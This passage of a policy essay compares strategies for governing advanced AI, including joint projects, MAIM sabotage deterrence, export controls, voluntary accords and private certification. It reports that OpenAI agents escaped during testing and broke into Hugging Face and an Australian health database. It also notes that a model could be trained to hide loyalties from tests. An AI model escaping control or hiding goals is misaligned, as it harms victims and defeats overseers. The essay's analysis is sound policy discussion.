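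Control of the project could also rotate, or at least expire. Intelsat's founders agreed to renegotiate their terms, and from 1973 the United States accepted a 40% cap on its votes and began to give up management of the system. Forethought would likewise replace its treaty within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But in 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A country whose lead was growing would have little reason to give up control on schedule. Rotating the leadership every few years would make it harder for one government to treat the project as its own, but would give each new leader a chance to abuse it.

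The last remedy is to put limits in the AI itself. Developers already write a "model spec", a document that describes how a model should behave, and Forethought proposes that the project's spec forbid the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If a president ordered the AI to help him cancel an election, it would refuse. Publishing the spec would let outsiders test whether the model followed it. But tests can miss a loyalty that someone has trained a model to hide, and whoever trains the next version can change the rules. An AI that sometimes refuses its operators' orders also troubles people who worry about loss of control.

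### Off-switches and missiles

Multi-sovereign deterrence, proposed in a 2026 online forum post, would back up these safeguards with force. It extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that rival states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

An international organisation would concentrate most frontier computing power, for both training and running models, at a few secure sites, where it would develop AI and monitor everything the systems did. The organisation itself could use advanced AI only for narrow purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Countries would apply to use the models for approved tasks, and quotas could later divide computing power by population and need. The executive, which a parliament could dismiss, would be strong and fast, like that of the European Coal and Steel Community,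 which began to integrate the industries of recent enemies in the early 1950s.

The main safeguard against capture is that members could shut the computers down without the organisation's consent. The suggested threshold is around 30% of members, so in an organisation of 40, any 12 could do it. If the shutdown switches failed, countries with suitable weapons could destroy the sites, which the organisation would deliberately build far from cities.

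A low threshold makes it hard for a few powerful states to protect a dangerous project, but it also gives a minority bargaining power. Once hospitals and banks depended on the organisation's AI, 12 governments could threaten to turn it off unless they got a larger quota.

The proposed way of achieving this is riskier still. European countries would warn in advance that they might act against anyone who developed advanced AI outside a cooperative framework, first with measures such as trade restrictions and, as a last resort, with missile strikes. The author hopes these warnings would persuade the United States and China to cooperate, but is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

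The missiles are also a less dependable safeguard than they seem. Few countries could carry out such a strike, and the organisation's AI would be helping to develop defensive military technology. If that technology worked, it could protect the data centres from the states that were supposed to be able to destroy them.

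## The case for a democratic lead and deterrence

Treaties, inspections and joint laboratories require rival governments to agree on rules. Two other strategies rely more on power. In the first, the United States and its democratic allies stay ahead in AI, deny their rivals the best chips and bargain from strength. In the second, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each great power threatens to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. The two strategies can conflict, because a government that believed in MAIM would expect a very large lead to provoke an attack.

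### Amodei's coalition

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity, but it also proposes a foreign policy called the "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with countries that supported the coalition. Amodei hoped that even the adversaries would eventually do better by taking that offer than by competing.

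Amodei's January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", gives a darker reason for the same coalition. He asks readers to picture a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. If only one government's military had such a "country", he doubts that anyone else could defend themselves. That government would also no longer depend on soldiers and officials to carry out its orders, and their reluctance to do so is one of the few limits on repression today.

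Amodei argues that other countries would need comparably powerful AI to defend themselves against AI-designed drones or cyberattacks. Each generation of AI also helps to build the next, so a country that fell behind might never catch up. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger because China combines strong AI developers with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He concludes that democracies should not sell China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres.

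In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips freely, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI and reject AI-powered repression at home. Countries that were not natural allies could join if they met the same standards. To show what was at stake, Amodei compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

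That comparison assumes that military power follows quickly from better models. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these factors.

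The physicist Max Tegmark presses the second point harder in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests. If nobody knows how to control AGI, a country gains nothing by building it first. Amodei partly accepts this in his later writing, since he now wants the leaders to slow down.

### How export controls work

The coalition's main tool, export controls, already exists. Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security before selling chips above a certain performance level, or the machines that make them, to China. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington can restrict what TSMC manufactures in Taiwan for Chinese customers.

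America could not do this alone. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Anthropic's head of national security policy explains that the United States shares its advantage in chipmaking with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. He expects that advantage to last only until China can make chipmaking equipment itself.

Export licences are hard to enforce. A company in Singapore might buy chips legally and then secretly ship them to China. To catch this, officials need to know who bought each chip, require the buyer to report any resale, and visit the data centre to count the chips.

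By late 2026 a Chinese developer had several routes to frontier AI, and the controls covered some much better than others.

| Route | American policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the most advanced chips | Prohibits sales | Smuggling through other countries |
| Buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip | Open to sales | Beijing has avoided it in order to develop its own chips |
| Buy advanced chipmaking machines | Prohibits sales | China is investing heavily in its own |
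| Rent chips in foreign data centres | Tightened limits in November 2026 | Officials must monitor sites in many countries |
| Learn from American models' answers | No sanctions as of September 2026 | The requests can look like ordinary use |

Most of these details come from NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, which also reports that the administration had held back from tougher action against smuggling in Southeast Asia. Amodei supports two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step toward stricter controls.

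### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

The controls have probably limited China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but American companies spend so much on data centres that they would probably lead even without the controls. Stronger evidence comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

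The gap between the models is much smaller. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. SiliconANGLE reports that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, slightly ahead of two other Chinese models. Independent evaluations in 2026 put the leading Chinese systems only months behind, though the index scores do not convert neatly into time. NDTV reports that China has kept narrowing the gap despite the restrictions.

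A developer with far fewer chips can stay this close partly by using them efficiently and partly by getting around the rules. Smuggled chips may account for about a third of China's compute. Chinese companies can also use distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said many AI companies use the technique.

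Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, projects that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed both loopholes. Xiao Qian, a governance researcher at Tsinghua University, points out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A narrowing gap does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them.

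The controls may do more to limit how many copies of a model China can run than how capable its best model is. One good training run takes a fraction of a country's chips, whereas running millions of agents takes a great many. The number of copies matters a lot for Amodei's purposes, since his "country" gets its power from its population as well as its intelligence. But a government that wants a model for hacking or weapons research does not need millions of copies.

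China can also retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths, which go into missiles and drones, and has used that control to make Trump retreat from tariffs of over 100%. It also blocked a proposed rule that would have exposed many more Chinese companies to American sanctions. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. Washington therefore cannot tighten the controls as far as their supporters would like without risking its own supplies.

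### Spending the lead

The coalition Amodei first proposed would have developed AI as quickly as it could. His later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower progress but kept the coalition. Democracies would still try to make their lead "as large as possible", but would use some of it to make their models safer.

How long democracies could slow AI development depends on how far ahead they are. Amodei thinks even "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The current lead is only months. A slowdown of that length would use up even the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for if China kept going at full speed.

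He therefore needs China to slow down too, and KPBS quotes him as writing that pacing worldwide "will require cooperation with China". According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he also recognises how hard it would be to verify that an authoritarian state was keeping its promises. But his plan asks Beijing to cooperate with a coalition that is openly trying to keep China behind.

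Chinese commentators noticed this at once. According to Stan, the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while restricting its access to chips and trying to widen the American lead. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Some Western readers reacted similarly to his June proposal. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described it as "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

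One way to reconcile the two aims is to use pressure on China as leverage. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to win a deal that limits both countries. The United States would then have to be willing to ease the pressure once China agreed, which would be very hard for a coalition set on the largest possible lead.

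The American government has adopted only half of Amodei's strategy. Trump has kept the main chip controls but called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. After meeting Xi in September, he told reporters that he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI because "we're leading by a lot", according to The Irish Times.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make its members' supply chains less dependent on China. No member could do this alone, because advanced chips need Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Taiwanese or South Korean factories. Pax Silica's declaration is non-binding, so its value depends on whether governments follow it with investment and coordinated trade rules.

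Pax Silica has much looser membership requirements than the coalition Amodei describes, which would require members to reject AI-powered repression. It is open to governments with something useful to contribute. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both hereditary monarchies, joined in January 2026. Admitting them makes sense for a supply chain because Gulf states have energy and money to invest in data centres, but it weakens any claim that the group is an alliance of democracies.

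China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, says such "exclusive small circles" force countries to pick sides, The Irish Times reports. He has a point, because chip controls only work if other countries enforce them against China. But China uses its rare earths for political leverage in the same way. Rivalry can also give smaller countries more choice. When the Chinese company Huawei bid to build AI data centres for Egypt's government, for example, American officials hurried to make a counteroffer.

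### The threat of sabotage

MAIM starts from the opposite assumption about how a rival would respond to a large lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that no great power would wait for another to overtake it decisively. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

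Suppose the United States began a crash programme to build superintelligence first. If American developers lost control of the system, people in China could die along with everyone else. If they kept control, the system might invent weapons that left China defenceless, for instance by revealing the location of every nuclear submarine. China would be in danger either way, so it would have good reason to disable the project early, and the United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese one.

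Sabotage is also much easier than defence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as normal construction, and spies or hackers might still get in. They conclude that a government planning a bid for dominance should expect it to fail, and that this expectation could restrain everyone without a treaty.

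The steps of escalation they describe run from quiet to catastrophic:

1. **Espionage.** A government finds out what its rival is building.
2. **Covert sabotage.** It interferes with the project in ways that may look like ordinary technical failures.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** It disrupts data centres or their power supplies and accepts that the rival will notice.
4. **Physical attacks.** It damages those sites by force.
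5. **Wider hostilities.** It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They hope the lower steps will be enough and consider physical attacks probably unnecessary.

### What MAIM needs

Each government must be able to see what the other is building. Otherwise it might miss a dangerous project or attack a data centre that was only running a chatbot. Spies can provide some of this information, but Hendrycks and colleagues prefer inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. MAIM may be able to begin without a treaty, but an agreement on access would make it much safer.

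The threats also have to stay credible, which requires the data centres to remain vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar in 1972, when they limited their missile defences to preserve nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying large data centres, and want companies to build them far from cities. Companies would have to accept leaving their most expensive property open to attack.

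Finally, both sides need to know what would trigger an attack and what each step means. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They give the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if research sped up only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

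Recursive self-improvement is an unclear red line because it may have no obvious starting point. Companies already use AI to help build its successors, and people's share of that work may shrink gradually. The United States and China have not yet publicly defined an AI "incident", which should be much easier than agreeing on when sabotage would be justified.

### The critics and the replies

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would find it harder to monitor a rival's progress than MAIM assumes. They can spot a data centre by satellite, but not a better algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues think espionage against most AI companies is fairly easy, and a government might hesitate to start a project if it merely suspected that spies would find it. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about secret projects, but a nervous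 government with poor information might still attack a project that threatened nobody.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would recognise. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first, in peacetime, over a research project whose results were still uncertain. Its rival might doubt that it would strike and continue the project.

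In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics that MAIM does not depend on a close match with nuclear deterrence. Much of their case rests on the weakness of the alternatives. They argue that a voluntary halt without verification would invite cheating, and that a national project to win the race would invite the attacks that MAIM predicts. These are strong objections to those plans, but they do not show that MAIM would be stable. Barnett and Scher at MIRI, for example, rate the risk of war as high under a regime of sabotage.

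Once a model has been trained, sabotage may also work less well than its supporters expect. An attack can interrupt a training run, but after the run ends, someone may already have copied the weights onto a portable drive. The threat of sabotage is therefore most useful before training ends, when nobody knows for certain how dangerous the model will be and an attack is hardest to justify.

An accident could also provoke retaliation. If American AI agents escaped and broke into Chinese systems, officials in Beijing who already expected sabotage might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack.

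It is plausible that governments will spy on one another's AI projects and sometimes interfere with them, but much less plausible that this will lead to a stable peace. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the stand-off will give governments a reason to agree on inspections, and do not intend it to last for decades.

They also favour export controls, but mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. If they are right that great powers will not accept a large disadvantage, the coalition Amodei wants would be in most danger when it pulled clearly ahead. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher quoted by Stan, says that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". In a crisis, a rival could easily see such a company as a target.

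### Would a democratic lead prevent repression?

A democratic lead in AI could help Taiwan or Ukraine withstand an attacker's drones and hackers, but it would do far less for a dissident in China, because a government can watch its own citizens with AI that is well behind the frontier. Amodei concedes that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome inside China. He also warns that several powers could each repress their own people even if none could conquer the others.

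He hopes a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. The coalition might deter an invasion or stop the sale of surveillance equipment abroad, but making a nuclear-armed government take down its own cameras would be far harder.

The leading democracy could also turn AI on its own people. Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI as the second most serious threat, ahead of AI companies such as his own. Today, a president who wanted to use the army against the public would need thousands of soldiers to obey, and some would refuse, but a handful of people might be able to command an army of autonomous drones. Existing law may not prevent mass surveillance. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could sort the recordings to find out who was disloyal.

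Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". To help enforce this, he proposes banning fully autonomous weapons at home and requiring them to obey court orders abroad. He would also stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's. These measures would make abuse harder, but governments would have to adopt them while being told that they must not fall behind.

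Anthropic's business shows how hard it is to arm a democracy without also making repression easier. The company has had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and has supplied its models to classified networks through Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track migrants. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* concludes that the company's products could help strengthen autocracy at home. A supplier can set conditions, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons suggests a government may not accept them.

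If Amodei is right about runaway advantage, this problem is worse, because a leading democracy that lost its elections and courts would be almost impossible to catch. Its allies would have some influence for as long as its data centres needed Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. But Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make its own advanced chips in case it loses access to Taiwan, and if it succeeded, its allies would have much less influence.

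## The case against a global authority

Critics of global governance worry that a world regulator might be hard for anyone to restrain, as might a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies. They would leave limits on AI to national laws, competition between companies, and voluntary standards for developers. Most of them still want some rules. Most countries already punish fraud and hacking, and a parliament that finds a gap in its laws can fill it without waiting for other countries.

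### Capture with no way out

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the people it is supposed to regulate. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable to capture, since a handful of companies have most of the expertise and evidence it would need. Those companies might even welcome heavy rules, because a compliance department of a hundred people is a minor expense for Google but could bankrupt a start-up with thirty employees.

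The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover far more models later, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. If one country set such a threshold, its start-ups could move and its customers could buy from abroad, but neither would be possible under a global regulator.

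Governments can capture an international body. Russia led the campaign for a UN convention on cybercrime. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, although human rights groups warned that repressive states could use its evidence-sharing rules against their critics. An AI body could start with a narrow mandate and reserve seats for the leading AI countries, but its members could widen the mandate later.

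### Mistakes made everywhere at once

A bad national law mostly harms one country, and other governments can see what went wrong, but a bad global rule can last much longer. The UN's 1961 drugs convention put cannabis in its most restrictive category, alongside heroin. Governments didn't remove it from that category until December 2020, by 27 votes to 25, after the World Health Organization's experts advised that it didn't belong there.

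National policy can change much faster. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Seventeen months later, he signed an order that brought back review of frontier models before release, but made it voluntary (PPC Land, 2026). Whichever decision was the mistake, the United States could try both without the agreement of 192 other governments.

Governments that regulate separately can also learn from one another. Now that the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on frontier developers, other governments can watch whether companies keep products out of Europe and whether serious incidents become rarer, then copy the rules or avoid them. If every country had adopted the rules at once, governments could not compare places that have them with places that don't.

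This argument is strongest when a country's mistakes are survivable and affect only that country. A badly designed law on hiring software meets both conditions, but an engineered pathogen may meet neither, since one careless country could expose everyone. The argument is therefore much stronger against global rules for all AI than against a few minimum rules for the most dangerous systems.

### Nowhere else to go

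An authority that enforced a worldwide ban on large training runs would have to track advanced chips and their use. The MIRI draft treaty would also let officials decide which AI research nobody may fund, teach or publish. As long as countries have different laws, a researcher who thinks such a rule is wrong can work somewhere else, and a dissident can flee to a country whose government won't hand over her data. Universal enforcement would remove both options, even if every official meant well.

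How much this should worry people depends on what the authority could do. An institution that only published test methods and called meetings would hardly threaten anyone's freedom. Inspectors may also be able to check a data centre without reading its users' messages. Ball doubts that anyone could achieve absolute control over AI development and thinks governance should aim for "a modicum of order".

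### What the US government says

Trump made the political case against a global authority at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. In the passage that RedState's *Trump* (2026) transcribes, most of his reasons are about winning. He said that the United States led China "by a lot", that whoever wins superintelligence (his term for AI in general) "wins", and that he would not stifle something many people expect to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also said that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely and that law enforcement would "rein things in" if necessary.

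Trump also dismissed the warnings about AI, saying they came from the "very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years (Gulf News, *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*). Even if that were true of some campaigners, it would be weak evidence about AI. Some of the most alarming evidence comes from OpenAI, which disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

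Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave the Security Council a fuller argument the next day. He said a prosperous future would depend on "sovereign nations", responsible companies and "free people who refuse to be ruled by fear", and that a global regulator would not secure it. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* also quotes him telling other governments that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and that "you should do the same for your people." He still supported some cooperation, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices.

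### Liberty or advantage?

The American position combines an argument from liberty with an argument from advantage. Kratsios made the first when he told the Council that his government's main duty was to let citizens benefit from AI while protecting their "liberty and way of life" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). If a world regulator threatens liberty, it threatens Kenyans and Norwegians as much as Americans, and would even if the United States were far behind in AI.

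After his September meeting with Xi, Trump argued from the United States' lead in AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to The Irish Times. This is a reason for the leading country to refuse global rules, but countries that are behind have a reason to want them. If China overtook the United States, Washington would have the same reason to seek a treaty.

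American policy fits the second argument better. The United States uses export controls to restrict what a Taiwanese factory can make for Chinese customers, which is hard to reconcile with the advice that each country should legislate for its own people. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June the State Department's Jacob Helberg urged governments not to try to control every layer of the technology within their own borders. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. A country that followed his advice could write its own AI laws but would probably depend on American suppliers for the technology.

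The argument from liberty may be right whatever the motives of the government making it, but those motives make it less persuasive abroad. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with even Xi's position.

### The White House Accord

A week after the UN speech, on 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company promised to set up four layers of oversight:

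1. **Controls on the models.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also has to make sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** Employees check that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor.** An independent evaluator makes the same checks.
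4. **The board.** An independent committee of directors receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The controls apply while a company is developing a model and after release. As written, the accord therefore covers an escape during testing, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, more clearly than the EU's AI Act does.

The accord's weakness is that nobody can enforce it. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, but until they agree, each can choose its own auditor and decide what counts as a pass. Basu (2026) describes part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day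 of accelerating ambition*.

Most of the signatories had made similar promises before. Biden obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and when Apple signed on the following July, the White House (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the original 15 and had already agreed to let outsiders test the security of their models before release. The new accord adds audits of the companies' own controls and a role for their boards, but compliance still depends on the companies' goodwill.

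### Private certifiers

Ball's 2025 proposal would give companies a stronger reason to accept oversight. He does not want to leave frontier AI alone, since he thinks society has a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse. But he considers a central government regulator too slow for the job, so he would have private bodies do the checking. The scheme would work like this:

1. **A law.** The legislature creates the scheme and defines the legal protection it offers.
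2. **Licensed certifiers.** The government authorises several private bodies, which can compete on cost, technical standards and how they check compliance.
3. **A choice.** A developer decides whether to join. One that stays out breaks no law but remains exposed to lawsuits.
4. **Certification.** The certifier confirms that the developer meets a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. Ball wants oversight to cover the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally, because individual models change almost weekly.
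5. **Protection.** People harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model can no longer sue the developer under tort law, the branch of law that lets victims claim compensation. Civil rights and consumer protection laws still apply.
6. **Supervision.** The government oversees the certifiers so that they don't attract business by going easy on developers.

Suppose a thief uses a chatbot to break into a bank. The bank could ordinarily sue the chatbot's developer for failing to prevent the break-in. If the developer were certified, the bank could sue only the thief, who has probably disappeared. The bank would bear the loss so that other people could benefit from safer developers.

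The protection covers misuse by customers, so a company would presumably still be liable if its own agents escaped from a test and attacked someone. This distinction is sensible because a company has more control over its own tests than over what millions of customers do.

If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what their users do, immunity from lawsuits is worth little and few companies will pay for certification. Competition between certifiers could also make certification lax. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose products they rated, and gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. Ball's government supervisor is meant to prevent similar failures, but it would need enough expertise to judge the certifiers, and he doubts that governments can build that expertise quickly.

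### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether AI needs exceptional measures. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace in most important work, because hospitals and banks can't reorganise each time a new model comes out. That pace would give governments time to notice problems and respond.

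They also argue that the best place to stop misuse is often far from the model. A request to a model for a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks the same whether it comes from an accountant or a fraudster. But the email provider can see that the same message went to 50,000 strangers, and the bank can delay a suspicious payment.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing so that attacks and accidents do less damage. Governments would fund better defences, collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers. Restricting advanced AI to a few licensed developers could make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few systems.

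The Hugging Face attack gives this view some support. Clément Delangue, who runs the company, told the Security Council that "we defended ourselves with AI". He considers the "asymmetry of powerful AI" a bigger risk than powerful AI itself and sees open-source models as an important remedy, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Delangue has an interest in this conclusion because his company distributes open models, but he also has more experience than most with attacks by AI agents.

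The same attack shows a limit of the comparison with electricity. The slow spread of AI through the economy protects people only from changes that depend on adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so no customer had adopted them. Even one of the world's richest AI developers failed to prevent the escape, which weakens the reply that OpenAI's mistake was an ordinary failure of computer security that better engineering can fix. Other companies hit by the next escape may also be worse prepared than Hugging Face was.

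### Can national law reach a foreign developer?

On the day Kratsios told other governments to legislate for their own people, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, the Center on International Cooperation reports. Australia can make such an intrusion a crime, but without American help it cannot inspect OpenAI's test environments in the United States or order the company to secure them before the next test. Yoshua Bengio told the Council that AI posed a threat that "none can contain alone", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licences for frontier AI.

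Defenders of national rules can point out that a government can set conditions for selling in its market, as the EU does, and improve the security of its own databases. Police forces already cooperate on cybercrime without a world regulator. But losing access to Barbados would matter much less to a developer than losing access to the EU, and the threat has no effect on a developer that sells nothing in the country it harms.

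Some cross-border agreement therefore seems necessary, though it need not create a powerful authority. Amodei suggested to the Council that governments begin with "narrow" agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models. Governments could adopt both and leave enforcement to national regulators.

### Would voluntary duties survive competition?

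Companies sometimes restrain themselves without a law requiring it. By June 2026 Anthropic had limited its model Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, including banks and large technology companies, although Fortune (2026) reported that it had just added another 150 organisations. The restraint was real, but Anthropic still had some of the richest customers in the world.

The accord would face a harder test if an auditor found a serious flaw two weeks before a rival's launch. Fixing it might take three months. The board committee would have to either break a promise no court can enforce or lose customers who might not come back. Some boards would delay the release, but each would know that its competitors might not.

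Leaders of two of the companies that signed the accord had described this problem to the Security Council six days earlier. Amodei said that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary", but that managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company". Sam Altman of OpenAI said the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone" and that democratic governments had to shape them.

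The accord acknowledges that governments may later write its measures into law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. If Congress did so, American companies would no longer have to fear that an American rival would skip the audit. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, could still skip it unless it wanted to sell its models in the United States.

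## Does AI strengthen repression today?

Supporters of all five positions fear AI in the hands of a repressive government, but disagree about whether the most likely culprit is a foreign autocracy, a world authority or their own police. There is fairly good evidence that facial recognition has helped Chinese police prevent unrest. For most other countries and technologies, researchers can describe what governments have bought or built, but can't tell how much these tools have increased repression.

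Governments can jail their critics without AI. East Germany's secret police watched a population of about 16 million with roughly 90,000 employees and even more informants. AI might change how many people a government can watch with a given number of officials, and how quickly it can act on what it learns.

### Watching, sorting and censoring

A facial-recognition system converts each face on camera into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from identity photographs. This lets one officer search a day of footage from thousands of cameras for a single person, which would once have taken a large team.

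Even a low error rate matters when these systems scan enough people. Suppose a metro scans a million passengers a day and wrongly matches one in 10,000 to a watchlist, producing 100 false alarms. If ten people on the list travelled that day, about nine in ten of the people the police stopped would not be on it. A police force that answers to independent courts would have to address these errors, but a government that wants everyone to feel watched might tolerate them.

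Software can also link records that officials used to keep in separate places. In Xinjiang, the western Chinese region where most of the mainly Muslim Uyghur minority live, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that it combines biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data, as well as databases of second-hand cars. Records that may be harmless alone can together show officials whom a person visits and when her routine changes.

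Language models reduce the work needed to monitor what people write. Older censorship software looks for banned words, so Chinese internet users have referred to the Tiananmen Square massacre of 4 June 1989 as "May 35th". Censors had to notice each new euphemism and add it to a list, but a language model can often work out the meaning from context. At five seconds each, a person would need about 1,400 hours to read a million messages. A language model could sort them in a small fraction of that time and leave the suspicious ones for a human censor.

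### Did facial recognition reduce unrest in China?

Cheaper surveillance doesn't necessarily mean less protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested the connection by combining three sets of Chinese data:

- 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020, which a global database collected from news reports and classified as protests, demands or threats.
- Nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.
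- The software that 7,837 facial-recognition companies registered with the Chinese government.

They first checked whether local police buy more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) was one standard deviation higher, police signed about 0.2 standard deviations more contracts for facial recognition in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how widely a figure usually varies. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

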